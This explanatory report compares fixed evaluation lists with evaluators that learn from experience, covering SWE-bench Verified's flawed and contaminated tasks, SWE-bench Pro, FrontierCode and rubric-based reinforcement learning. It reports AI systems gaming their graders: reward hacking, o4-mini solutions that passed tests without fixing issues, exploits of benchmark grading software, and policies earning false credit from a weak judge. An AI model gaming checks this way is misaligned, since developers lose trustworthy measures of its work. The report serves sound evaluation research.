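# Fixed Evaluation Lists and Evaluators That Learn from Experience

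## What fixed lists and learning evaluators are, and how each can fail

An evaluator is any procedure that takes a piece of an AI system's work and returns a verdict, such as a pass or fail, a score, or a choice between two candidates. Developers use these verdicts to compare models, to decide whether a model is good enough to release, and to train the next one. Some evaluators apply a list written in advance, while others draw on a record of earlier judgements.

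Two teams might grade a coding assistant, a language model that writes changes to a program, in different ways. The first team uses ten tests, which it wrote before seeing any of the assistant's work and won't alter in response to anything the assistant does. Each test runs the changed program on some input and checks the output, and the grade is the number of tests that pass. The second team gives the same changes to a reviewer who has read thousands of earlier ones and roughly remembers which of them caused trouble later. If a change passes all ten tests through a clumsy workaround, the reviewer will probably object because similar workarounds have gone wrong before. But the reviewer may not be able to explain well why this change got a 6 when a similar one got a 7 last month.

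The ten tests are a *fixed list*, meaning test items or criteria that someone chooses before the evaluation and does not change in response to its results. The reviewer is an *experience-based evaluator*, whose verdicts depend on past judgements. A human reviewer keeps that experience in memory, while an AI evaluator keeps it in its trained weights (the numbers that training adjusts), in notes, or in a store of past cases. Neither approach is obviously safer. Much depends on how the verdict is used, and training is the most demanding use.

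### Training a model against a score

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error to increase a number called the reward. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a thermostat that begins by switching the heater on and off at random. It earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target temperature and nothing otherwise. Over many rounds it learns to heat the room when the room is cold, because doing so earned points, without anyone having to write that rule down.

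With a language model the loop is much the same. The model under training, which the field calls the *policy*, receives a prompt and writes an answer. An evaluator scores the answer. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights so that answers with good scores become more likely and answers with bad scores less likely, and the loop starts again with new prompts. The core of the update is short:

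$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ gives that answer. The gradient term gives the direction to move the weights to make the answer more likely. $\Psi$ represents how good the answer was, usually relative to the policy's average. The evaluator enters the formula only through $\Psi$, so if it doesn't measure some aspect of quality, the update contains no information about that aspect.

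For arithmetic or code, a mechanical check can supply the score. Most writing has no such check, and human ratings are, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts it, "costly, slow, and inconsistent". Developers therefore train a second model to stand in for the raters. This is a *reward model*: a model trained on preference judgements to give an output a numerical score. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. Training then adjusts the reward model $r$ so that it gives the chosen answer $y_c$ a higher score than the rejected answer $y_r$, under the assumption that

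$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,\,y_c) - r(x,\,y_r))}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 50%. If the first leads by two points, the chance is about 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding a hundred to every score would not change it, and a reward of 7 has no meaning on its own.

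A *judge* is a language model that scores or compares outputs. Some judges are specially trained for this, but they don't have to be. The operator gives the judge a question, one or more answers, and instructions for assessing them. The instructions often include a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt or one kind of task. A rubric for a medical question might give five points for telling the patient to go to hospital and two for mentioning a drug interaction.

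The *optimisation pressure* on an evaluator is how hard developers train or select a policy to score well with it. Picking the best of four answers by score applies a little pressure, while a long training run that updates the weights after every batch of answers applies a great deal. Developers commonly limit the pressure by subtracting from the score a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as.

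### Measurement and target

The same evaluator can be used to measure a model or to train it. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to a feature that the company is now retiring, describes one set of scoring tools "used for evals and fine-tuning". The tools include checks that two strings match, short programs, and a second model that acts as a judge.

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that two research fields with little contact are both trying to build a program that reads generated text and returns a number close to what an expert would give. Reward models score outputs to improve a model directly, while evaluation metrics score them to find out where a model needs improving. Both have trouble with spurious cues such as length or a confident tone. Yet citations from either field to the other make up less than 10% of the total, and researchers have invented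 separate terms for the same methods. Gehrmann wants the fields to share their methods but, because of Goodhart's law, warns against using one evaluator for both purposes.

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This happens partly because a measure usually matches the goal behind it only over the range of cases that people have seen. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that strong optimisation can push a system out of that range, to cases where the measure has little to do with the goal.

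In machine learning the result is *reward hacking*, in which the policy exploits flaws in its evaluator to get high scores without learning the behaviour its developers intended. For example, a coding assistant might recognise the ten test inputs and return the ten expected outputs. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. A policy that hacks a reward model may score well on new prompts too, because it has become better at earning a score that doesn't fully match what its developers wanted.

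*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a precise definition of when a reward can be hacked. The proxy reward is the score that training uses, and the true reward is what people care about. The proxy is unhackable if raising the policy's expected proxy reward can never lower its expected true reward. If the policy can be any probabilistic rule for choosing actions, this condition holds only in trivial cases, where one of the two rewards is constant or both rank all policies identically. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Outside those cases, some shift in behaviour raises the proxy sum and lowers the true one. The theorem shows that a harmful shift exists, but whether training finds it depends on the evaluator and on how strongly training optimizes the proxy.

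To find out whether a gain is real, developers need a *reference evaluator*, a stronger or independent evaluator that they keep out of training. OpenAI recommends using human experts in this role. A model that has hacked its grader will score well with the grader but poorly with the experts.

Keeping an evaluator out of training is hard. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes how a judge for search systems can lose its value without anybody cheating. Researchers first confirm that the judge agrees with human assessors. Builders then find that putting the same kind of judge inside their systems improves the results, and humans see the improvement too. Once most systems contain the judge, the leaderboard ranks them by how closely they match it. In the extreme case, a scorer that defines the relevant documents as the top 20 results of BM25, an old keyword-ranking method, gives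 BM25 a perfect score. The researchers' original check was sound, but it covered only systems built before the judge became a component, and builders can absorb any replacement judge in the same way. The essay therefore recommends comparing the judge with fresh human judgements in every cycle.

### From fixed lists to updating evaluators

Evaluators differ in how much they change. Fixed lists, such as the ten tests or SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 coding tasks, are at one end of the range. A *trained-once evaluator* comes next. It learns from experience, but its developers freeze it after training. For example, a reward model trained on raters' choices in January and still used in June applies the January preferences. An *updating evaluator*, at the other end, keeps changing while in use. One kind is a judge that looks up its own earlier decisions as precedents. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop,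 Janusko and colleagues, 2026) proposes another kind, a system for maintaining judges of chatbots. The system collects feedback on the judge's scores, watches for errors, and rewrites the judge's instructions when errors accumulate.

The categories overlap. *Deep Learning for Physicists* mentions that developers can train a policy against a reward model, gather new human feedback on the improved policy, use it to refine the reward model, and repeat the process. The reward model is frozen within each round but updated over the course of a year.

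Rubrics are also a mixed case. The criteria are a fixed list, but a judge has to decide from experience whether an answer "explains the risk clearly". A rubric can fail because the list omits something that matters, or because the judge mistakes a confident paragraph for a clear one.

### Four kinds of failure

*Manipulability* is how easily the judged party can get a better verdict without improving quality. Reward hacking occurs when training teaches the judged party to do this.

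*Drift* is a change over time in the verdict an evaluator gives to the same work. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, considers a company that tracks its product with an outside provider's judge. If the average score falls, the company can't tell from the average alone whether the product got worse or the provider updated the judge without telling anyone. Li proposes keeping a set of old examples with human labels and having the current judge score them again at regular intervals. Changes in the product cannot affect those examples, so if their scores shift by more than chance would explain, the judge has changed.

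A frozen evaluator does not drift in this sense, but its owner may replace it. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, treat each version $v$ of a judge as a measuring instrument that gives a piece of work $x$ the score

$$s_v(x) = g_v\big(w_v^\top z(x) + b_v\big)$$

where $z(x)$ collects assessments on separate criteria such as soundness and novelty, $w_v$ weighs them, $b_v$ is an offset, and $g_v$ converts the result into a score. If only the offset changes, all work moves up or down together and a conversion table repairs the damage. If the weights change direction, some pairs of works trade places, and the only remedy is to score everything again. If $g_v$ goes flat, nearly everything gets the same score and the new judge is useless for the purpose, however sensible its written comments.

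*Staleness* is the growing mismatch between an unchanged evaluator and what its users want it to measure. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) lists several causes for test sets: models approach the maximum score, the answers leak into training data, the task stops mattering, or the meaning of a label changes in the outside world. Some authors call this "drift". Kleinkop and colleagues use "judge drift" to mean a fixed judge's loss of agreement with human standards as the incoming cases change. This report calls that staleness, because the judge's verdict on any given case stays the same.

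A *coverage gap* is an important quality that the evaluator does not test or has no experience with. It can exist from the start.

| | Fixed list (ten tests) | Trained-once evaluator (a frozen reward model) | Updating evaluator (a judge revised from feedback) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulability | The assistant returns the expected outputs without doing the computation | Long, confident answers score higher whether or not they are better | People who supply slanted feedback change later verdicts |
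| Drift | None, as long as the tests and the software around them stay the same | None, until a new version replaces it | The same change earns a 7 in March and a 5 in June |
| Staleness | The tests exercise a feature that users have abandoned | The scores reflect what raters liked two years ago | Small where feedback is recent, larger where it has dried up |
| Coverage gap | No test looks at readability | The raters never saw a security flaw | Users seldom report harm that appears months later |

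### Why escaping staleness costs some drift

The same program, run through the same ten tests, passes as many next year as it does today. This makes fixed lists good for tracking progress, but it also means they can become outdated. Suppose reviewers once accepted a certain way of storing passwords and now consider it a flaw. An evaluator that still accepts it is wrong today, and one that was right both then and now must have changed its verdict on the same code, which is drift by definition.

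Much staleness may come from new kinds of work, and an evaluator can to some extent learn about these without changing its old verdicts. If a team adds an eleventh test to a list of ten, the first ten results still stand. But people quote the total, and a program that used to score ten out of ten may now score ten out of eleven. Changes to a learning evaluator are harder to contain, because the same weights or instructions produce its verdicts on both old and new work. Kleinkop and colleagues note that rewriting a prompt to correct known mistakes can introduce errors on cases that went well before. So an evaluator that updates can keep its drift small, but it can seldom avoid drift altogether.

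School testing ran into this problem decades ago. The National Academies' *Setting New Standards* (2017) cites a maxim from 1990 that guides the main US survey of pupils' attainment: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." The report also concedes that curricula and teaching methods change.

Some drift is therefore a correction, where the evaluator has followed a real change in standards, and some is an error caused by a skewed run of recent feedback or an unannounced software update. Li's old examples can show that a judge has drifted but not whether it should have, because their human labels are also a fixed list and may be out of date.

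## SWE-bench Verified, a fixed list of 500 coding tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. For about eighteen months it was the usual measure of how well AI systems write software, and companies quoted their scores on it when they launched new models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting those scores and advised other developers to do the same. The tasks had not changed since their release, but the models had become much stronger and engineers had learned a good deal about what the tests actually checked.

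### How OpenAI built the list

The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. A user reports a bug or asks for a feature in a post called an issue. Someone then proposes a change to the code, usually with new tests, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the project. Researchers published the original SWE-bench in 2023, with 2,294 tasks made from issues in 12 Python projects.

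For each task, the AI system receives the issue text and the project's code as it stood before the human fix, then edits the code without seeing the tests. The grader then runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and passes with the human fix, so it checks whether the change resolves the issue. The second group passes both before and after the human fix, so it catches changes that break something else. The system gets credit only if every test passes.

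Many of the original tasks were unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue reports that a function ignores one of its settings. The hidden test passes only if the function gives a warning in the exact wording that the maintainers agreed on in a discussion the AI system never sees.

OpenAI asked 93 Python developers to review 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague the issue was, and again for how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI drew the final 500 from the rest. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new list, compared with 16% of the old one. Success rates also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that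 the filter had mostly removed impossible tasks rather than merely hard ones.

The remaining tasks left gaps in the list's coverage from the start. Most were small. The developers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take under 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) counts 161 that need a change of just one or two lines. All 500 are in Python, and the tests don't measure whether the new code is readable.

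### The appeal of a repeatable score

Anyone can download the tasks, run a model on them and get a grade without hiring an expert. Because the list stays the same, developers can also compare a 2025 model's score with a 2024 model's.

OpenAI also used the benchmark in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to track dangerous capabilities, as one of several measures of how well a model can work on its own. Unfair tasks make a model look weaker than it is, which could lead OpenAI to underestimate the model's risk.

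A model's score also depends on its *scaffold*, the software that lets it open files and run commands. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on a smaller version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page from a research institute that runs the benchmark itself, describes a major upgrade of its scaffold and other settings in February 2026. Scores rose significantly, and the default chart now leaves out all earlier results. Epoch AI also runs only 484 of the 500 tasks because the others don't work reliably on its machines, but this matters far less than the scaffold. Epoch AI calculates that the omission could shift a score by at most 3.2 points. The quality of a comparison over time therefore depends on how thoroughly old models have been rerun in the new set-up.

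### Tests that reject correct solutions

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

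In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were *narrow*: they required some detail of the code that a correct solution doesn't need. In 18.8%, they were *wide*: they checked for behaviour the task description didn't specify. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other problems.

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has narrow tests. The issue is a request for the component of pylint that draws diagrams of a program to take account of type hints, which are notes that state what kind of value a variable holds. The human who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, although it appears nowhere in the issue. A solution that reads type hints perfectly but has no function with that name fails at the import, before any diagram is checked.

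The example of wide tests comes from SymPy, a mathematics library with a function that solves equations of the form

$$x^n \equiv a \pmod p$$

where the task is to find every $x$ whose $n$-th power leaves the same remainder as $a$ on division by $p$. When $p$ divides $a$, one answer is $x = 0$, and the function was leaving it out. With $a = 289$, $n = 5$ and $p = 17$, for instance, 289 is $17^2$ and leaves no remainder, so zero works. The issue asks for this missing answer. But the human change also settled two other issues with the same function, and its tests cover all three. Models often made the fix that the description asked for and then failed on the two problems that nobody had told them about.

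The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose those tasks because o3, a strong model, kept failing them, so they were more likely to have broken tests. The audit found flaws in about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full list. The true number may be higher because nobody examined the other 362 tasks as closely. However, o3 solved those tasks consistently, so their tests evidently accept at least some solutions. Even 16.4% is well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had earlier been confident of.

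If the 82 tasks were impossible, no system could score above 83.6%. The best system had already reached 80.9%, so the benchmark could measure at most another 2.7 percentage points of improvement.

Three reviewers checked each task in 2024 and missed this flaw, even though narrow tests were among the problems they were looking for. They probably missed it because it is hard to spot just by reading the tests. A line that imports a function looks harmless until dozens of working solutions have failed on it, and the reviewers had few working solutions to look at.

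### What the models had already seen

Some systems do pass the nearly impossible tasks. OpenAI counted 31 such tasks that GPT-5.2 had solved, and it attributes this to *contamination*, the presence of test material in a model's training data. The 12 projects and the human fixes are public, and OpenAI had warned about contamination when it released the list.

To gauge the extent of the problem, OpenAI had one model question three others, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. All three could reproduce details of some tasks, including the human fix in some cases, that they must have seen in training. The test didn't measure how much this exposure raised their scores.

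The effect is probably largest where the tests are bad. One task from Django, a framework for building websites, has tests that require a new parameter with a particular name, which the issue doesn't give. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of Django had introduced the parameter. A model without the fix in its training data would have had to guess the name. Narrow tests like these favour a model that has memorised the answer over a capable programmer who has no memory of the project. As scores rise and fewer fair tasks remain unsolved, tasks of this kind account for more of the difference between leading models.

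*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites earlier evidence on the size of the effect. In two older coding benchmarks, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) found performance gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the problems that most resembled training data and those that resembled it least. Memory may not explain all of the difference, since problems that resemble a lot of published code may also be easier.

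Contamination makes the list stale, since a pass is now weaker evidence of skill than it was in 2024. It can also be a form of manipulation, because a developer could deliberately train on the public fixes to raise its score, and outsiders couldn't tell from the result whether this was deliberate or accidental.

### Tests that accept wrong solutions

The tests also pass some incorrect changes. A project's developers write tests to check one particular change, and these may not catch every wrong alternative. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, where a change had to pass a database password to another program. The password must be text, so the human fix converts it to text first. The original test uses only a password that is already text, so twenty-five AI-written changes passed without the conversion.

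Yu and colleagues used language models to write stronger tests. They looked for affected code that no test exercised, then generated plausible but wrong fixes and added tests to catch them. They applied the new tests to 11,041 changes that had passed the original tests, all from the top 30 systems on the leaderboard, and 2,184 (19.78%) failed. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. An earlier project, *UTBoost* (2025), had found only 169 wrongly accepted changes in SWE-bench Verified, though correcting the errors it found altered 24.4% of the rankings.

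The stronger tests could themselves be too narrow, since they were written by a model that could see the human fix. Yu and colleagues had a model loosen any test that seemed to require incidental details, and three models voted on whether each alternative fix was equivalent. This should reduce the problem, but it relies on much the same judgement that the tests were supposed to replace, so the 19.78% is best read as an estimate.

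The two kinds of error could cancel out in the average score, but not in a ranking, because weak tests favor systems that write careless code and narrow tests favor systems that have memorized the original solution.

None of this requires a model to look for weaknesses in the tests, though some models do. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own records in late 2025 for solutions that passed the tests without fixing the issue. It found five among the 498 tasks it ran with OpenAI's o4-mini, and none for the four other models it checked. Failed attempts to get round the intended task were much more common across its benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that researchers obtained high scores on eight benchmarks by exploiting the grading software, without solving any tasks. Fixing individual weaknesses helps,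 but a proof based on a mathematical model described later shows that published lists leave gaps.

### What maintainers would merge

Maintainers may not want a code change even when it is correct. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) bases its case for a new benchmark partly on experiments by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. In METR's March 2026 study, four active maintainers from three of SWE-bench Verified's twelve projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, much as they would review a real contribution. The changes covered 95 tasks and came from five models, the newest from late 2025. Nobody told the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a change.

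The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a 34% acceptance rate would become 50%. After this correction, acceptance was on average about 24 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was about 35 points. Even on the adjusted figures, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of these changes were only untidy, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the issue.

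METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better, since each had one attempt and couldn't revise in response to comments, as a human contributor normally would. The maintainers were also working on old versions of the code without their usual automatic checks. The gap may have widened over time, but the evidence is weak and gets weaker when only the leading models are counted. All five models are now old, so the study is better evidence about the two ways of grading than about what current systems can do.

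METR also assumed that a maintainer would reject any change that failed the tests. In a check of 27 tasks, it found only one where the tests had rejected a valid change. OpenAI's audit found such errors more often, but it examined tasks that models often fail, while METR's sample was neither random nor aimed at those tasks. The assumption is probably fine for most of the list but poor for the hardest tasks.

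Maintainers had once accepted all 47 human changes, but this time maintainers of the same projects accepted only 68% of them, turning down about 15. Standards may have risen, which would be a reasonable kind of drift, or different maintainers may have different preferences. Either way, expert judgement is much less consistent than a test suite, even if it measures something closer to what people want.

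### SWE-bench Pro and its withdrawal

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers move to SWE-bench Pro, which Deng and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had published in September 2025. Its 1,865 tasks come from 41 projects in several programming languages. They are much larger than the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with an average fix of 107 lines across four files.

Deng and colleagues tried to repair both of the older list's main faults. To limit contamination, they took the 731 public tasks from projects whose licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms, hoping that AI companies would avoid training on such code. Another 858 tasks stay secret so that researchers can later check whether models have become too well adapted to the public ones. The last 276 come from private code that Scale AI bought from start-ups. To prevent narrow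 tests from rejecting good work, they gave each task a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names of the functions that the tests look for, details that would have made the pylint task fair.

The repaired tasks come with a detailed list of requirements, so they no longer test one part of a programmer's job, working out what a vague request involves. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks can be underspecified and that a version without the requirements might be interesting.

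GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the private ones. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of commercial code. Contamination of the public tasks would produce the same pattern, and we can't tell from the two scores alone which caused the gap.

The recommendation lasted five months, until July 2026, when OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. An automated filter marked 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 of these as broken, while a separate group of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken. Many of the faults were familiar, including tests that were too strict, requirements missing from the description and tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. Other tasks had descriptions that pointed towards the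 wrong behaviour. Unlike the 59.4% from February, this estimate applies to the whole public list. It could be low, because the agents and engineers only saw tasks that the filter had marked.

Over eight months the best score on those public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. The later score is surprisingly high given the audit. If 200 tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so at least 7.7 points of the score came from broken tasks. With the engineers' count of 249, the sound share falls to 65.9% and the minimum rises to 14.4 points. Weak tests would explain some of these passes, and lucky guesses or memorisation some of the rest. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5.5 included a footnote about evidence of memorisation on SWE-bench Pro.

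Outsiders can't work out the proportions, because OpenAI published the findings of both audits without saying which tasks it had judged to be broken. In 2024, however, it had released all of its reviewers' ratings. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail that includes the results of manual review, any hidden requirements, the checks for leaked answers and a second score on the cleanest tasks. This seems a modest request, since the labs that run such audits already have most of the information.

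### FrontierCode and the maintainer's standard

In its July audit, OpenAI called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had released one called FrontierCode in June. It tests whether a maintainer would merge a model's code change. More than 20 maintainers wrote its 150 original tasks for projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each task.

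Maintainers don't review each new answer. They write down in advance what they would look for, and divide it into blockers, which would stop a merge, and lesser points with weights. If $c_i$ is 1 when a change meets criterion $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the weight of that criterion, then

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the change fails any blocker} \\[4pt] \dfrac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

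so an elegant change that fails one blocker gets nothing. Ordinary tests check some of the criteria. For others, a language model reads the code and judges, say, whether it follows the project's conventions. Lu and colleagues also deal with narrow tests in a new way, by having a language model adjust the tests to the names that the AI system happened to choose.

One of their examples shows what the maintainer's judgement adds. The task is to create a function that prints warnings and to use it throughout a program. For a warning several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the others directly to the same place. The user sees the same text as with the approved version, so the change would pass a test of the output. But if somebody later changes where the function sends warnings, the first line will be separated from the rest. The maintainer had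 made this a blocker, so the change scored zero. Programmers would disagree about whether that is good judgement or too harsh a penalty for a fault that has not yet caused any harm.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) introduces larger tasks with 43% more blockers and puts more weight on thoroughness. If the request mentions a bug in one place and similar code has the same bug, a thorough system is supposed to fix both. This is close to what OpenAI had condemned as a wide test, since both check for something the request leaves out. The difference is whether a competent contributor could have inferred the requirement. A careful programmer would look for a second copy of a bug, but nothing in the SymPy issue pointed to the other two problems. That distinction seems sensible, but someone has to judge each task separately because no mechanical rule can make it.

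In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers had found subtle faults in the merged version. One of Cognition's automated audits found a security hole in merged code. A low score on FrontierCode may therefore mean that a model's work falls short of a standard that much human work also fails to meet.

The new version also breaks the line of comparison, as the scores that Cognition published for both versions make clear:

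| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

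SWE-2 is Cognition's own model, built on Kimi K3. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) opened with the model's 50.0% on the older version. A month and a half later, SWE-2 had dropped from third place in this group to sixth. The larger tasks may be harder for all but the strongest models, and Kimi K3's similar fall fits that explanation. Or Cognition may have unintentionally developed SWE-2 in ways that suited the older version. Cognition deserves credit for publishing a result so unflattering to its own product, but outsiders have no good way to choose between the explanations.

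Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private to prevent contamination. Lu and colleagues report an 81% lower rate of wrongly accepted solutions than SWE-bench Pro, but nobody else can rerun the tasks to check the figure. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels the benchmark "Not enough info". SWE-bench Verified is open, which let models memorise the answers but also let Yu and colleagues find the weak tests. FrontierCode is better protected against memorisation, but users have to trust Cognition, which sells one of the products being graded.

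FrontierCode is still mostly a fixed list. The maintainers drew on their experience when they wrote the criteria, but the criteria won't change if a project later changes its conventions. The exception is the judge that applies the less mechanical criteria, and it can misread the code. To guard against bad grades, each task's author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then writes four solutions of varying quality to check whether the better ones score higher.

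## Fixed rubrics read by an AI judge in training

FrontierCode uses a judge only for criteria that ordinary tests can't check. In medicine and most writing, nearly all criteria are of this kind. To train a model on such work, developers can write a rubric for each prompt, have a judge score every answer against it, and use the score as the reward. The rubric and the judge stay fixed during training, while the policy gets hundreds of updates in which to learn what the judge will accept.

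### How a rubric becomes a reward

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the rubric back to educational testing. The simplest kind of criterion asks whether an answer does something, not how well it does it, so the judge only has to say yes or no. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine these verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1:

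$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for a fault. The verdict $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion describes the answer and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a patient describes chest pain. The rubric gives 5 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted and 2 for listing warning signs. Suggesting a dose of a prescription drug has a weight of −2, which here means that an answer earns 2 points for not doing it. An answer that recommends an ambulance, lists the warning signs and suggests no drug earns 5 + 2 + 2 = 9 of the 12 possible points, a reward of 0.75. If the answer also contains the words "if the pain lasts", a careless judge might count them as a question about duration and raise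 the reward to 12/12, or 1.

Most of the studies in this area train with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, often 16. If another answer in the group really did ask about duration, it should score 12 against 9 for the answer that didn't, and training should reinforce it. With the false credit the two answers tie, so the update no longer favours asking the question. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, point out that removing one false credit can move an answer from above its group's average to below it, so that training discourages it instead of reinforcing it.

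The formula also allows points earned on other criteria to outweigh a fault. An answer that meets all three positive criteria but suggests a dose earns 10/12, more than the safer answer's 9/12. *V-Rubrics* (2026) uses a stricter rule: a confirmed fault cancels all other credit, much like FrontierCode's blockers.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Rubrics as Rewards* that training with rubrics could work considerably better than training on a judge's overall mark. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt from a reference answer. They tested the policies on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics by physicians. A policy trained on overall marks from 1 to 10 scored 23.9%, and one trained with rubrics scored 35.9%. Rubrics written without reference answers were worse, and the score was 32.0%. A single generic list for all prompts also did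 badly because it missed what particular questions needed.

In the most successful version, the judge read the rubric but gave one overall mark. Gunjal and colleagues found the weighted sum easier to interpret but more brittle. Later studies have mostly used the weighted sum.

### False credit grows during training

Mahmoud and colleagues studied how much of a rise in reward comes from better answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection written by language models. All its weights are positive, and faults are phrased as things to avoid. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings the same.

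The reference evaluator was a panel of three frontier models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On answers from the policy before training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and it wrongly gave credit more often than it wrongly withheld it. In science, 19.8% of its verdicts wrongly gave credit and 4.4% wrongly withheld it.

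To follow what happened next, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an *exploitation rate*. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w_k N_k J_k}{\sum w_k N_k}$$

The sums run over every criterion for 300 test prompts. $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but didn't 25 steps earlier, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the policy gains credit for two criteria with weights 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the first, the rate is 3/5, or 60%.

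The rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science under the weak judge. Under the strong judge it showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The main runs used a policy with 7 billion parameters, but policies with 14 and 32 billion showed much the same rise under the weak medical judge. These figures probably understate the problem, because a single dissenting panel member is enough to clear a credit.

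A share like this can rise because false credits multiply or because real improvements run out, and both seem to have happened in the weak medical run. The panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, so the policy did learn something useful. The panel's score then slipped to 0.36 while the training judge's score kept rising. A new credit from the judge was much weaker evidence of quality at the end than at the start, even though the judge hadn't drifted. This staleness set in during a run of about a day and a half.

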